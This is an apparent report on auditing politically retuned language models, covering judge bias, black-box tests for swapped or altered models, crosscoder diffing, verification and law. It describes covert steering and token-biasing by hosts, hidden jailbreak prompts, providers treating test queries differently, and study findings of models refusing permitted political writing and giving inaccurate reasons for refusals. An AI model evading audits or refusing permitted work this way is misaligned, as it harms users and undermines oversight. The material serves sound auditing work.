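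Two AI judges can share a bias, so agreement between them is not enough to validate their ratings. Anthropic found that its Claude graders agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% to 94% of the time, while agreement in a similar evaluation with human graders was only 85%. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Judges can also reward politeness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

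These errors matter most when they affect one model more than the other. If fine-tuning made Heron-Civic's answers shorter, a judge that favours longer answers could wrongly score it as less balanced. Human readers should score a random sample of answers from both models, in mixed order and without knowing which model wrote which. They should also read a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree. The auditor should report agreement separately for each of the four parts, since a judge that detects refusals reliably may be poor at assessing framing.

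### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose 20% of Heron's answers favour the government, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 35% in Heron-Civic. Two conventions set the size of the test. A 5% significance level means that if the models don't differ, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the rise is real, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The number of independent answers needed from each model is

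$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.20, $p_2$ is 0.35 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.275. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The two square roots are about 0.631 and 0.622, so

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 \times 0.631 + 0.84 \times 0.622)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 138$$

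But answers to five paraphrases of one question are not independent. If Heron-Civic favours the government in one wording, it will probably do so in the others. The design effect measures how many times more answers this makes necessary. With $m$ paraphrases per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between their answers, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$$

The auditor therefore needs about $138 \times 3 = 414$ answers from each model, or 83 questions with five paraphrases each. New questions add more information than new paraphrases. With ten paraphrases per question, the auditor would still need 76 questions, and the number of answers would rise to about 760.

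With a design effect of 3, an auditor who treated the 414 answers as independent would wrongly find a shift in about 26% of comparisons between identical models, instead of the intended 5%. Abboud and colleagues allowed for the dependence between answers by resampling whole scenarios rather than single answers when they calculated their margins of error. Timoneda repeated his analysis with the answers grouped by conversation.

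The figure of 83 questions is slightly higher than necessary because the formula assumes that each model gets different questions, and asking both the same ones removes some of the variation. Detecting a rise half as large, from 20% to 27.5%, takes about 300 questions. Reporting a separate result for each topic takes a full set of questions per topic, and an auditor who tests 20 topics at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average. Comparing the gaps between exchanged versions, as in the formula for $S$, also takes more answers because it combines four percentages instead of two.

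### What a difference proves

If Heron-Civic favours the government clearly more often than Heron under the same settings, some change made between the two models shifted its political defaults. The audit can't show whether anyone intended the shift, or who. Adapting a model to a language can be enough to shift its answers. For example, the Ukrainian model Lapa gave Russian war narratives more weight than its base model did. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text that looks like ordinary workplace guidance can also shift a model's answers.

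If another adaptation of Heron to the same language shows the same shift, the language or the available texts may be responsible. If only Heron-Civic shows it, the foundation's choice of examples is the more likely cause. Control questions, whose answers should not change, are also useful because a large change on them would suggest a fault in the scoring. Graham and colleagues used control questions about "left" and "right" in the literal sense. Scores on these moved by at most 0.024 in the fine-tuned versions of Gemma, while training on left-leaning economics moved answers about criminal justice, health and science by 0.13 each.

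A shift that appears only on subjects in which one government has a stake, and always favours that government, is more suspicious than a general drift. It still doesn't prove intent, since training text from a controlled press could produce the same pattern. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the training examples, the system prompt, a contract or the people involved. Timoneda makes the same distinction for Grok. The change between versions matched the stated politics of Grok's owner, but the conversations could not show whether xAI had planned it.

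A shift in a model's answers also does not show that the model influences users. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models instructed to argue one side moved Americans' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with uninstructed models. The researchers detected no persuasive effect from the uninstructed models, even though those models differed in their measured political positions.

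An audit that finds no shift may have missed one. At 80% power, an audit misses one in five real shifts of the size it was designed to find, and more of the smaller ones. It covers only the subjects, languages and identities that the auditor tried, and it can't detect a slant that Heron-Civic shares with Heron.

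## Checking a model's identity and its internals

An auditor who finds a political shift between Heron and Heron-Civic doesn't know whether Ask the City runs Heron-Civic. The host may have swapped in a cheaper model or altered its copy of Heron-Civic. Asking the application which model it uses is unreliable. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, includes an answer in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, while steered, calls itself a language model "trained by OpenAI". An auditor can instead run statistical tests on the application's answers or, with access to the weights, examine the model's internals.

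### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a model's answers vary, the auditor has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs. Suppose Heron, run locally, opens its answer about the port of Orlen with "The government" 60% of the time. If a service runs Heron with the same settings, about 60 out of 100 answers should open that way, and the count will usually fall between 50 and 70. If the count is 30, the service almost certainly differs from the local setup in some way.

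Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the auditor needs to turn each one into a number. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called the log-rank. At each position in an answer, the auditor's copy of the named model ranks every token in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The log-rank is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer containing only the most likely token at each position scores 0, and unexpected wording raises the score.

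For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy, then works out where the service's score falls among the local ones:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the service's answer to prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ are the scores of the $m$ local answers, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers and ties with none, $r_i$ is 0.73. If the service runs the named model, the values over 100 prompts should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Another model tends to use words to which the named model assigns low probability, which moves the values towards 1. The test flags the service if a spread this uneven would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

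Zhu and colleagues tried this on small open-weight models, mixing altered answers with genuine ones in every proportion from none to all. On average across those proportions, the test detected hidden jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, 86% to 90% of the time. It detected copies quantised to 4 bits 39% to 64% of the time, but copies quantised to 8 bits only 5% to 13%, which is close to the false-alarm rate. It also detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 500 examples. When the genuine model ran on a different type of GPU, the test raised a false alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly more than the intended 5%.

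The test assumes that the auditor and the service use the same temperature and other settings, which hosts often don't publish. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated an adapted version of the test to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test detected none of the services that had replaced 10% of their answers.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

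*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of settings by asking for obscure facts. Most models give the same answers on common facts, and a model may give a different answer each time on very obscure ones. The useful facts are in between, where a model consistently gives one answer, right or wrong, and other models often give another. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives the boiling point of the solvent hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C.

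In a trial with four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. A single mismatch therefore means little, so the test uses between 105 and 681 questions per model. The auditor first puts them to a trusted reference service, usually the developer's own, and measures how often it contradicts its earlier answers. From this the auditor calculates $p_0$, a cautious upper estimate of the normal mismatch rate. If the suspect service gives $k$ mismatches in $n$ answers, the auditor computes

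$$p = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

and raises an alarm if $p$ is below 5%. The reference service for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on 1.3% of its questions. One reseller's version gave mismatches on 13.4% and set off the alarm, while another, at 5.4%, did not.

Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the named model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 44 checks of a genuine model against its own reference, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%. In 80 further checks with role prompts and other additions, it raised two false alarms, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose answers were already inconsistent. Once the questions exist, an audit costs at most $0.67 in API fees. On 11 resale platforms, 12 of 42 services gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised,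 but Fang and colleagues could not determine the cause.

An auditor can use this test on closed models because it doesn't require access to the weights. But it is designed to ignore system prompts and quantisation, and it flagged none of nine quantised services, so it is poorly suited to finding political changes. A council could add almost any political instruction to the system prompt without changing the model's answers about boiling points.

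### Allowing for a provider's settings

*API-TAIL* takes the provider's unknown settings into account. The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 questions and scores it with a local copy of the named model. The score is based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is high for unlikely tokens:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal expected at that position. Answers from the named model should score around 0, and in theory only about one in 740 exceeds 3.

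An unusual temperature shifts all the scores together, while sending some requests to a cheaper model raises only a few. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores come closest to cancelling out, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

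If a host replaces 10% of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from another model. Detection depends on how many of those differ noticeably from the original model's answers. The test always detected a DeepSeek model replacing Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. When the replacement was Qwen's previous release, which is the same size, the test detected it 33% of the time with short answers and 69% with long ones. When that older model was served from its developer's own platform, the rate for long answers fell to zero. The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations.

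The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary services. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

### Would these tests detect political retuning?

None of the main experiments with these three tests included a steered model or one fine-tuned on political text.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Main alterations tested | Detection | False alarms |
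|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | The named model's weights and the service's settings | Quantising, jailbreak prompts, small fine-tunes, replacement | 86% to 90% for jailbreak prompts, 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies | 6% to 9% on a different GPU |
| KBF | A trusted reference service | Full or partial replacement | 155 of 155 full replacements | 0 of 44, and 2 of 80 with added prompts |
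| API-TAIL | The named model's weights | Replacement of part of the answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations, with 10% replaced | At most 6.9% on ordinary services |

The jailbreak prompts and small fine-tunes are the closest substitutes for political changes. The *API-TAIL* data also include an accidental example, a host that openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged this host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The flag would be a false alarm for someone checking only the model's identity, but it would help someone looking for hidden instructions. This suggests that tests based on wording could detect a strong political instruction.

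The auditor would also have to ask about the topics the host has altered. Zhu and colleagues mostly used ordinary conversations, and Mei and colleagues added code and mathematics. Prompts like these will almost never reveal that a host has altered only answers about the port of Orlen. Both tests work with any prompt, so an auditor could use political questions instead. With *API-TAIL*, however, steering that shifts every answer by a similar amount might look like a change of temperature, which the method is designed to remove.

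A test can raise an alarm without showing what has changed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) stresses this limit for tests of political bias. A dishonest provider may also recognise test queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few services are altered. Suppose 5% of 2,000 services are altered, and a test has 69% power and a 6.9% false-alarm rate. It catches 69 of the 100 altered services and wrongly flags about 131 of the other 1,900. Only about 34% of its alarms are right:

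$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.69}{0.05 \times 0.69 + 0.95 \times 0.069} \approx 0.34$$

The two rates come from different experiments in *API-TAIL*, both with long answers. The 69% is for Qwen, and the 6.9% is the highest rate for any ordinary host of Gemma. If the power and the highest false-alarm rate are taken from the same experiment, 95% of alarms would be right for Qwen and 43% for Gemma. The Gemma figure is pessimistic because one host caused most of the false alarms. At the average false-alarm rate across the nine Gemma hosts, 0.9%, 85% of alarms would be right.

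A reporter whose test flags a service should therefore repeat the test with new questions before publishing. At the rates in the example, 84% of services flagged twice would be altered if the two tests' errors were independent. However, if a host's unusual but legitimate settings caused the first flag, they may well cause a second.

### Comparing a derivative with its base model

An auditor who has the weights of both Heron and Heron-Civic can subtract one set from the other if the models have the same architecture. The difference shows which layers the foundation changed and by how much. If the foundation merged a LoRA adapter of rank 32, the difference for each matrix will have a rank of at most 32, apart from rounding. The comparison can therefore reveal how the foundation made the change, but not whether the change affected the model's grammar or its answers about a disputed border.

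The auditor can run the same texts through both models and compare their activations. If the auditor already suspects a particular political leaning, they can use a probe to check for it. To search more broadly, they can break the activations down into features, which are directions that each respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as travel advice or legal deadlines. Only a small fraction of the features are active at once, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

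Jiralerspong and Bricken report that earlier researchers compared base models with their fine-tuned versions to study emergent misalignment. Others made the same kind of comparison to study "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only when they encounter a particular cue. In both cases, as in retuning, somebody changed a finished model by training it further.

### One dictionary for two models

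Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the approach to models from different developers, using a tool called a crosscoder. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features that describes the activations of two models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because these help to reconstruct both models' activations. The researchers therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and left 90% shared. The crosscoder approximates the activations $h^A$ and $h^B$ as

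$$h^A \approx \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A \qquad\qquad h^B \approx \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the reserved sets, $S$ is the shared set, $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $d_i$ is its direction in each model.

They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, taken from the middle layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as both models processed the same text. Half the text came from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active at a time. Claude described each feature based on the ten texts that activated it most, and flagged features that might be harmful.

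One of the features reserved for Qwen responded to text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken called it "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. A feature reserved for Llama responded to comparisons between countries, especially ones that favoured the United States. They called this feature "American exceptionalism".

To check whether these features affected answers, they steered the models along each feature's direction at a range of strengths. They tested the first feature with 30 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and the second with 30 questions about the United States. Claude scored the answers from 1 to 5 for agreement with the Chinese government or belief in American superiority, and separately scored their coherence.

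Strengthening the CCP feature made Qwen's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and weakening it made them less favourable. When asked about Tiananmen Square, Qwen refused to answer without steering, produced propaganda when the feature was strengthened, and gave a more truthful answer when it was weakened. Strengthening the American feature turned Llama's balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect. Each feature had almost no effect in the other model. The steered models also brought up the Communist Party or American greatness when asked about other countries, so the features concern particular countries, not propaganda or patriotism in general.

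The American feature shows that a model can contain a national slant that does not appear in its ordinary answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know where either feature came from, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone intended it. They also found a CCP feature in a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. That version may have inherited the feature from its base model, but DeepSeek's training could also explain it.

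### The false-positive problem

Each model's reserved set contained 6,553 features, most of which did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had fixed the size of these sets in advance, so the crosscoder would fill them even if the models differed very little. The features with the highest exclusivity scores included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen. Both models can presumably discuss both subjects but may represent them differently.

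The exclusivity score is also imperfect. To compute it, the researchers translated each direction into the other model's activations and compared the effects of steering. A poor translation could make a shared feature look exclusive.

Claude's screening narrowed the reserved features to 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these concerned subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar features appeared in both lists. Only five political features had a clear effect when steered: the two national features and Qwen's features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

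Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models. They also found a feature that controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Because they had not expected it, this feature is better evidence that the method can reveal unknown differences.

The results also varied between training runs. Of the five dictionaries with reserved sets trained for Llama and Qwen, all contained the CCP feature, four contained the American one and two the Taiwan one. An auditor who finds no feature for a disputed border in one run therefore cannot conclude that the model has none.

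In preliminary experiments, the version with reserved sets also had trouble comparing base models with fine-tuned ones, which an auditor of Heron-Civic needs to do. Earlier crosscoders have worked for such comparisons, though not always consistently. Each pair of models took about 96 GPU-hours on high-end processors, and interpreting the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude. At present, the method can suggest what to investigate, but the auditor has to confirm any suspicion by steering the model and testing its answers.

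### When the weights are clean but the service is not

Inspecting Heron-Civic's published weights cannot show what the host does while running them. The host could load the exact published file, then steer the activations in memory. The file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, would still match. A hosted model can also differ from the published one by accident, as Perplexity's quantised copy of R1 1776 did.

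*The Invisible Editorial Layer* describes another change that leaves the weights and the prompt untouched. Just before the software picks a token, the host can raise or lower the scores of certain tokens, for example to make "reform" more likely than "crackdown". As with steering, there is no hidden text for users to extract. Auditors might still detect the change from response times, token probabilities or privileged access to the host's systems.

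It may be possible to train a model to report steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) did this with seven models of 7 to 70 billion weights. The best detection rate was 95.5% for concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. However, the training made the models 4 to 25 percentage points easier to steer on a test of factual questions. A dishonest host could also use a version without this training or filter out the reports.

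Without the host's help, an auditor can still compare the service's political answers with those of a local copy of the model that uses the declared system prompt and documents. If the answers differ by more than the service's settings can explain, the host or deployer has probably made an undeclared change.

### What verified computation could prove

A host that cooperates can provide stronger evidence. The simplest method is replay, in which the host records the full input, the settings and the answer, and an auditor uses the published weights to check whether the model would plausibly have produced that answer. Different GPUs round numbers differently, so the results won't match exactly, but Mei and colleagues point to methods that allow for this.

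Replay takes fairly little compute for an open-weight model, because the auditor can check a finished answer in one pass through the model, while generating it took one pass per token. Scoring 200 answers for *API-TAIL* took two to eight GPU-minutes, and checking one answer in 100 should add no more than about 1% to a service's computing costs. The auditor also has to ask some of the questions anonymously and confirm that the host's records match the answers received. Otherwise the host could supply records from an unaltered copy of the model.

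Hardware attestation can provide evidence without a replay. Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a statement that identifies which program and files they loaded. If the statement covers the weights, the serving software and the system prompt, a user can check that an answer came from that combination. The host needs suitable processors and may lose some speed. Someone independent also has to inspect the software, since the processor will sign a statement even for a program that steers the model. Users must also trust the manufacturer and the security of the hardware.

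A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that an answer came from a particular computation, and it can keep the weights or the prompt secret. It doesn't require trust in the processor's manufacturer. But generating the proof takes far more computing than generating the answer, so proving every reply from a large model is hard to justify. Secrecy is also less valuable when the weights are public, although a deployer may still want to protect its prompt.

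Each of these methods can verify which computation produced an answer, but not whether the answer is politically balanced. If the foundation trained Heron-Civic to favour the government, a fully verified service would reproduce that slant. Verification also covers only the parts of the system that the host includes, so the host's proof does not cover a filter or document search that the council runs on a separate server.

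## Judging whether a customisation is acceptable

People who accept an audit's finding that Heron-Civic answers differently from Heron can still disagree about whether the foundation did anything wrong. Some argue that every country needs models suited to its own language and values. Others care most about free expression, want public bodies to buy only neutral systems, or want everyone to be free to alter the weights.

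### Local values, and whose they are

Governments that fund national models usually start from the claim that imported ones are already political. Language models "encode values and worldviews", according to Brookings, an American research institute, so a chatbot's errors about Argentine politics simply reflect its training data. The Ukrainian government has a practical reason for building its own model. Current tools under-represent Ukrainian and so serve Ukrainians less well, according to the OECD's *National Large Language Model* (2026). IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that India's IT ministry presented the models in November 2026 as part of an effort to meet the country's "technological, linguistic and societal requirements".

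Laws and customs also differ between countries. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, so a deployer has a reason to refuse some requests in Germany that it would not have in the United States. The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* describes a broader claim by authoritarian governments, that their societies should not have to accept Western values built into AI.

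Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they were made, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. A rule against all retuning would therefore rule out most of those 40.

Some of the keenest advocates of sovereign AI sell the equipment for it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history" (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog). A brief by the research institute Stanford HAI describes Huang and Nvidia as a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument for sovereign AI, but it doesn't refute it.

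Critics ask whose culture the model will codify. In Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, researchers from Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, accept that building AI to reflect local culture is sensible. But they warn that some governments will use local culture to justify censorship. Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, and in 2025 its science agency released a model to "understand Thai context and culture". The researchers expect developers who give in to government pressure to build such restrictions into their models, but they report no test of the Thai one. They also cite an experiment by the research lab Gazzetta, in which the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had more information than ChatGPT and Gemini about labour organising in China but withheld more of it.

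The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* quotes a critic named Duffy, who argues that "human rights accrue to humans", so giving a government control of a model doesn't necessarily empower the country's citizens. A local model also doesn't have to belong to a state. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them.

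The case for local models is strongest when a modifier adds something the imported model lacks, such as a language, a legal system or a neglected history. It is much weaker when the modifier removes accurate information.

### Who decides what neutral means

Advocates of neutrality argue that biased AI can stop people from forming opinions independently, which Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* calls "a key pillar in liberal democracy". According to City Journal, an American conservative magazine, public debate may narrow if the main systems all lean the same way, and users who sense the bias may lose trust in the technology. The argument for neutrality is especially strong for public bodies, because taxpayers of every party pay for them. The US government already requires neutrality in the AI it buys.

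But the same City Journal article calls such mandates "inherently fraught", since groups that disagree about core values will also disagree about what is neutral. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that nobody could achieve all three together. For example, a city's chatbot might summarise every party's manifesto at a length proportional to the original. The procedure treats every party the same, and the city may not want to favour anyone, but the party with the longest manifesto still gets the most space.

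*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes a definition that researchers can test by survey. An answer is neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it equally, and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Imagine three answers about the port of Orlen. Supporters and opponents of the closure approve of them at these rates:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents |
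|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

B is the neutral answer. A favours one side, and C is as even-handed as B but both sides like it less. The definition works better for disputes about policy than for disputes about facts, because if one side denies that an event took place, a vague answer may get more equal approval than a true one.

Defenders of a mandate can reply that buyers don't need a perfect definition of neutrality. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and Fisher and colleagues adopted this idea. A council could require its supplier to disclose all political instructions and to treat matching requests from opposing sides alike. Someone still has to choose the requests and mark the answers, and a government could do both in its own favour. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the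 Berkeley research centre CHAI, points out that political theorists care about who controls the evidence as well as whether it is good. Publishing the tests would at least let opposition parties run them too.

### Open weights for states and dissidents

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, governments can demand information about her, and spies can steal it. Closed models also generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which he says excludes billions of people. A model she downloads and runs on her own laptop avoids both problems.

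Gladstein is mainly concerned with privacy and access, but his argument also applies to political defaults because people can alter the models they download. An HRF newsletter praises models that people "under any government, can download, modify, and run privately". If a ministry trains a model to avoid a subject, its critics can use the same methods to reverse the change, as Perplexity tried to do with DeepSeek-R1. TÜBİTAK, Turkey's state research agency, plans to release its BİLGE models on 11 December 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *Türk yapay zekası "BİLGE" 11 Aralık'ta halkın hizmetine sunulacak*, users who accept the licence can install and adapt them. An opposition newspaper could then test a state's model for slant and, if the licence allows, publish a corrected version.

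In principle, states and dissidents have the same legal and technical freedom to customise a model, but a ministry can put its version in every school and office, while a dissident reaches only people who are willing to look for an alternative. Governments can also cut off access to new models. Vesteinsson (2026) reports for Freedom House, in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, that most Iranians had no internet access for about 88 days from February 2026. A model already on a laptop would have kept working, but few people could have downloaded a new one. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents that activists need.

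The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that developers cannot undo a release. It adds that Europeans who uncritically adopt Chinese models replace one dependency with another. HRF has raised a similar concern about activists who rely on models from companies in authoritarian states.

These objections show that open weights don't put dissidents on an equal footing with states, but not that keeping weights closed would help dissidents. Unlike a dissident, a government can commission its own version of a closed model, as the UAE's government did from OpenAI.

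### Five distinctions

Much of the disagreement is about five distinctions. The first is whether a modifier changed the model's **tone or its substance**. Formal pronouns and examples from local life are matters of tone, and hardly anyone objects to them. OpenAI's limits on localisation also rely on this distinction. Substance is what a reader could learn or conclude from the answer. Framing can be a matter of either. For example, the wording "a court quibbled with an earlier draft" makes a ruling seem trivial. A practical test is whether readers of the original and customised answers would believe different things about what happened or who disputes it.

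A deployer may also be **obeying a law or going further than it requires**. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models. They were asked, from Australia, to write protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that penalise such criticism, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five that don't. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about the Thai king, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarch, although the user was in Australia.

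Not every model showed this gap. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, refused 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% about the restrictive ones. The Board could not determine the cause. Speech laws don't explain every result, since Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

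The Board does not accept a law as a sufficient excuse, because laws that penalise criticism of the authorities breach international human rights law. Governments that put sovereignty first will reject this, but the two sides could still agree that a national restriction should not affect users in other countries. Social media companies already apply this rule when they block a post only in the country whose law forbids it.

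On **openness or concealment**, the Board wants companies to tell users when a law, company policy or government pressure affects an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. The model's own explanation is not enough because it can be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, declined to write flyers about Turkey's president, saying it would not target "any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five requested flyers about Donald Trump. Even an accurate notice may only weaken a chatbot's influence rather than remove it.

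It matters whether users have **a choice of models or only one**, because several slanted models may balance one another, which Fisher and colleagues call "neutrality through diversity". One concern, raised in City Journal, is that people will choose the model that agrees with them. Users can also have fewer choices than there are chatbots. The Oversight Board notes that one underlying model may power many companies' products, which may all inherit its refusals.

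The last distinction is between **a private publisher and a state**. A newspaper can take sides, and most people would allow its chatbot to do the same. A state has power over the people it informs and spends the money of citizens who oppose it, so the case for requiring it to be neutral is stronger. The distinction is less clear for a company that a state owns or directs. If officials choose the political line, it makes sense to judge the company's chatbot as if it were the state's own.

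### Three invented deployments

Three hypothetical applications in one country are all built on Heron. State schools provide a history tutor that follows the national curriculum. A ministry runs a chatbot on national history. When someone asks about 1974, it leaves out the day the army killed 300 strikers, though the original Heron model mentions it. The Harbour Party offers an assistant under its own name that argues for the party's programme. The verdicts in the table follow from each group's arguments and are not statements by its members.

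| Position | School tutor | Ministry chatbot | Party assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local control | Acceptable | Disputed between democratic and authoritarian supporters | Acceptable |
| Free expression | Acceptable if it also answers questions outside the curriculum | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Mandated neutrality | Depends on how the curriculum treats contested subjects | Unacceptable | Outside the mandate |
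| Open weights | Acceptable, preferably with published weights | Unacceptable, but no reason to restrict Heron | Acceptable |

The tutor changes substance as well as tone, since explaining a war to twelve-year-olds means leaving things out. It does so openly, under a curriculum that voters can change through parliament. The tutor's behaviour is harder to judge when a pupil asks about a colonial war that the curriculum doesn't cover. A short answer and a reading suggestion should satisfy everyone. A refusal would go beyond what the law requires, because the curriculum in this example sets out what schools must teach without forbidding anything else. It would also matter more than a refusal by an app the pupil had chosen, because pupils can't pick a different tutor in class. If the curriculum deliberately teaches that democracy is better than dictatorship, advocates of neutrality must either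 exempt that aim or call the curriculum biased.

The ministry's chatbot speaks for the state. It changes the substance of its answers by leaving out the killings, and it conceals the change, though no law requires the omission. Local culture is a poor defence, because the strikers' families belong to that culture too. An authoritarian government could answer that the state decides what belongs in the national history, and critics who believe in free expression have no common ground with it on that point. Those critics would still object if a law forbade any mention of the killings, though the legislature would then share the blame.

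A notice that the chatbot does not discuss the events of 1974 would be a real improvement, because readers would know to look elsewhere. Without one, Heron's availability helps very little, because someone who asks about 1974 and gets a plausible paragraph about the harvest has no reason to download another model. The case also shows why a neutrality rule based on balanced approval needs a separate accuracy requirement.

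The Harbour Party's assistant is partisan by design. Under the standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a model is neutral when it argues a side at the user's request, but not when it refuses to. Someone who opens the party's assistant and asks about the port has arguably requested the party's view. But a user who asks where to vote has not, and should get the same answer as anyone else. The assistant may choose which arguments to make, but being openly partisan doesn't excuse invented quotations or false claims about the party's opponents.

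The party could make the assistant unacceptable without changing its answers. If it offered the same software as an independent "Voter Guide", users would no longer know they were reading a party's case, and all four positions give reasons to object. If the party won the election and put the assistant on a government website under its own name, advocates of mandated neutrality would object because the state would be paying for one party's arguments. Someone who relies on diversity among models might tolerate it, as long as citizens could easily use another model.

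## Which laws require disclosure

The EU, the United States and China all require some disclosures from AI companies, but none generally requires anyone to tell users that a model's political defaults have been changed. The most common duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which doesn't inform them about how the model handles politics. Other duties cover how a model was trained or modified, but much of that information goes only to a regulator or a buyer. Older laws can also apply if a political change is part of an advertisement, a false sales claim or work for a foreign government.

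### Telling EU users that they face an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure that people know they are interacting with AI by the time the interaction begins. A provider is a body that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company also becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing one, for example with new training data, and puts the modified system into service under its own name.

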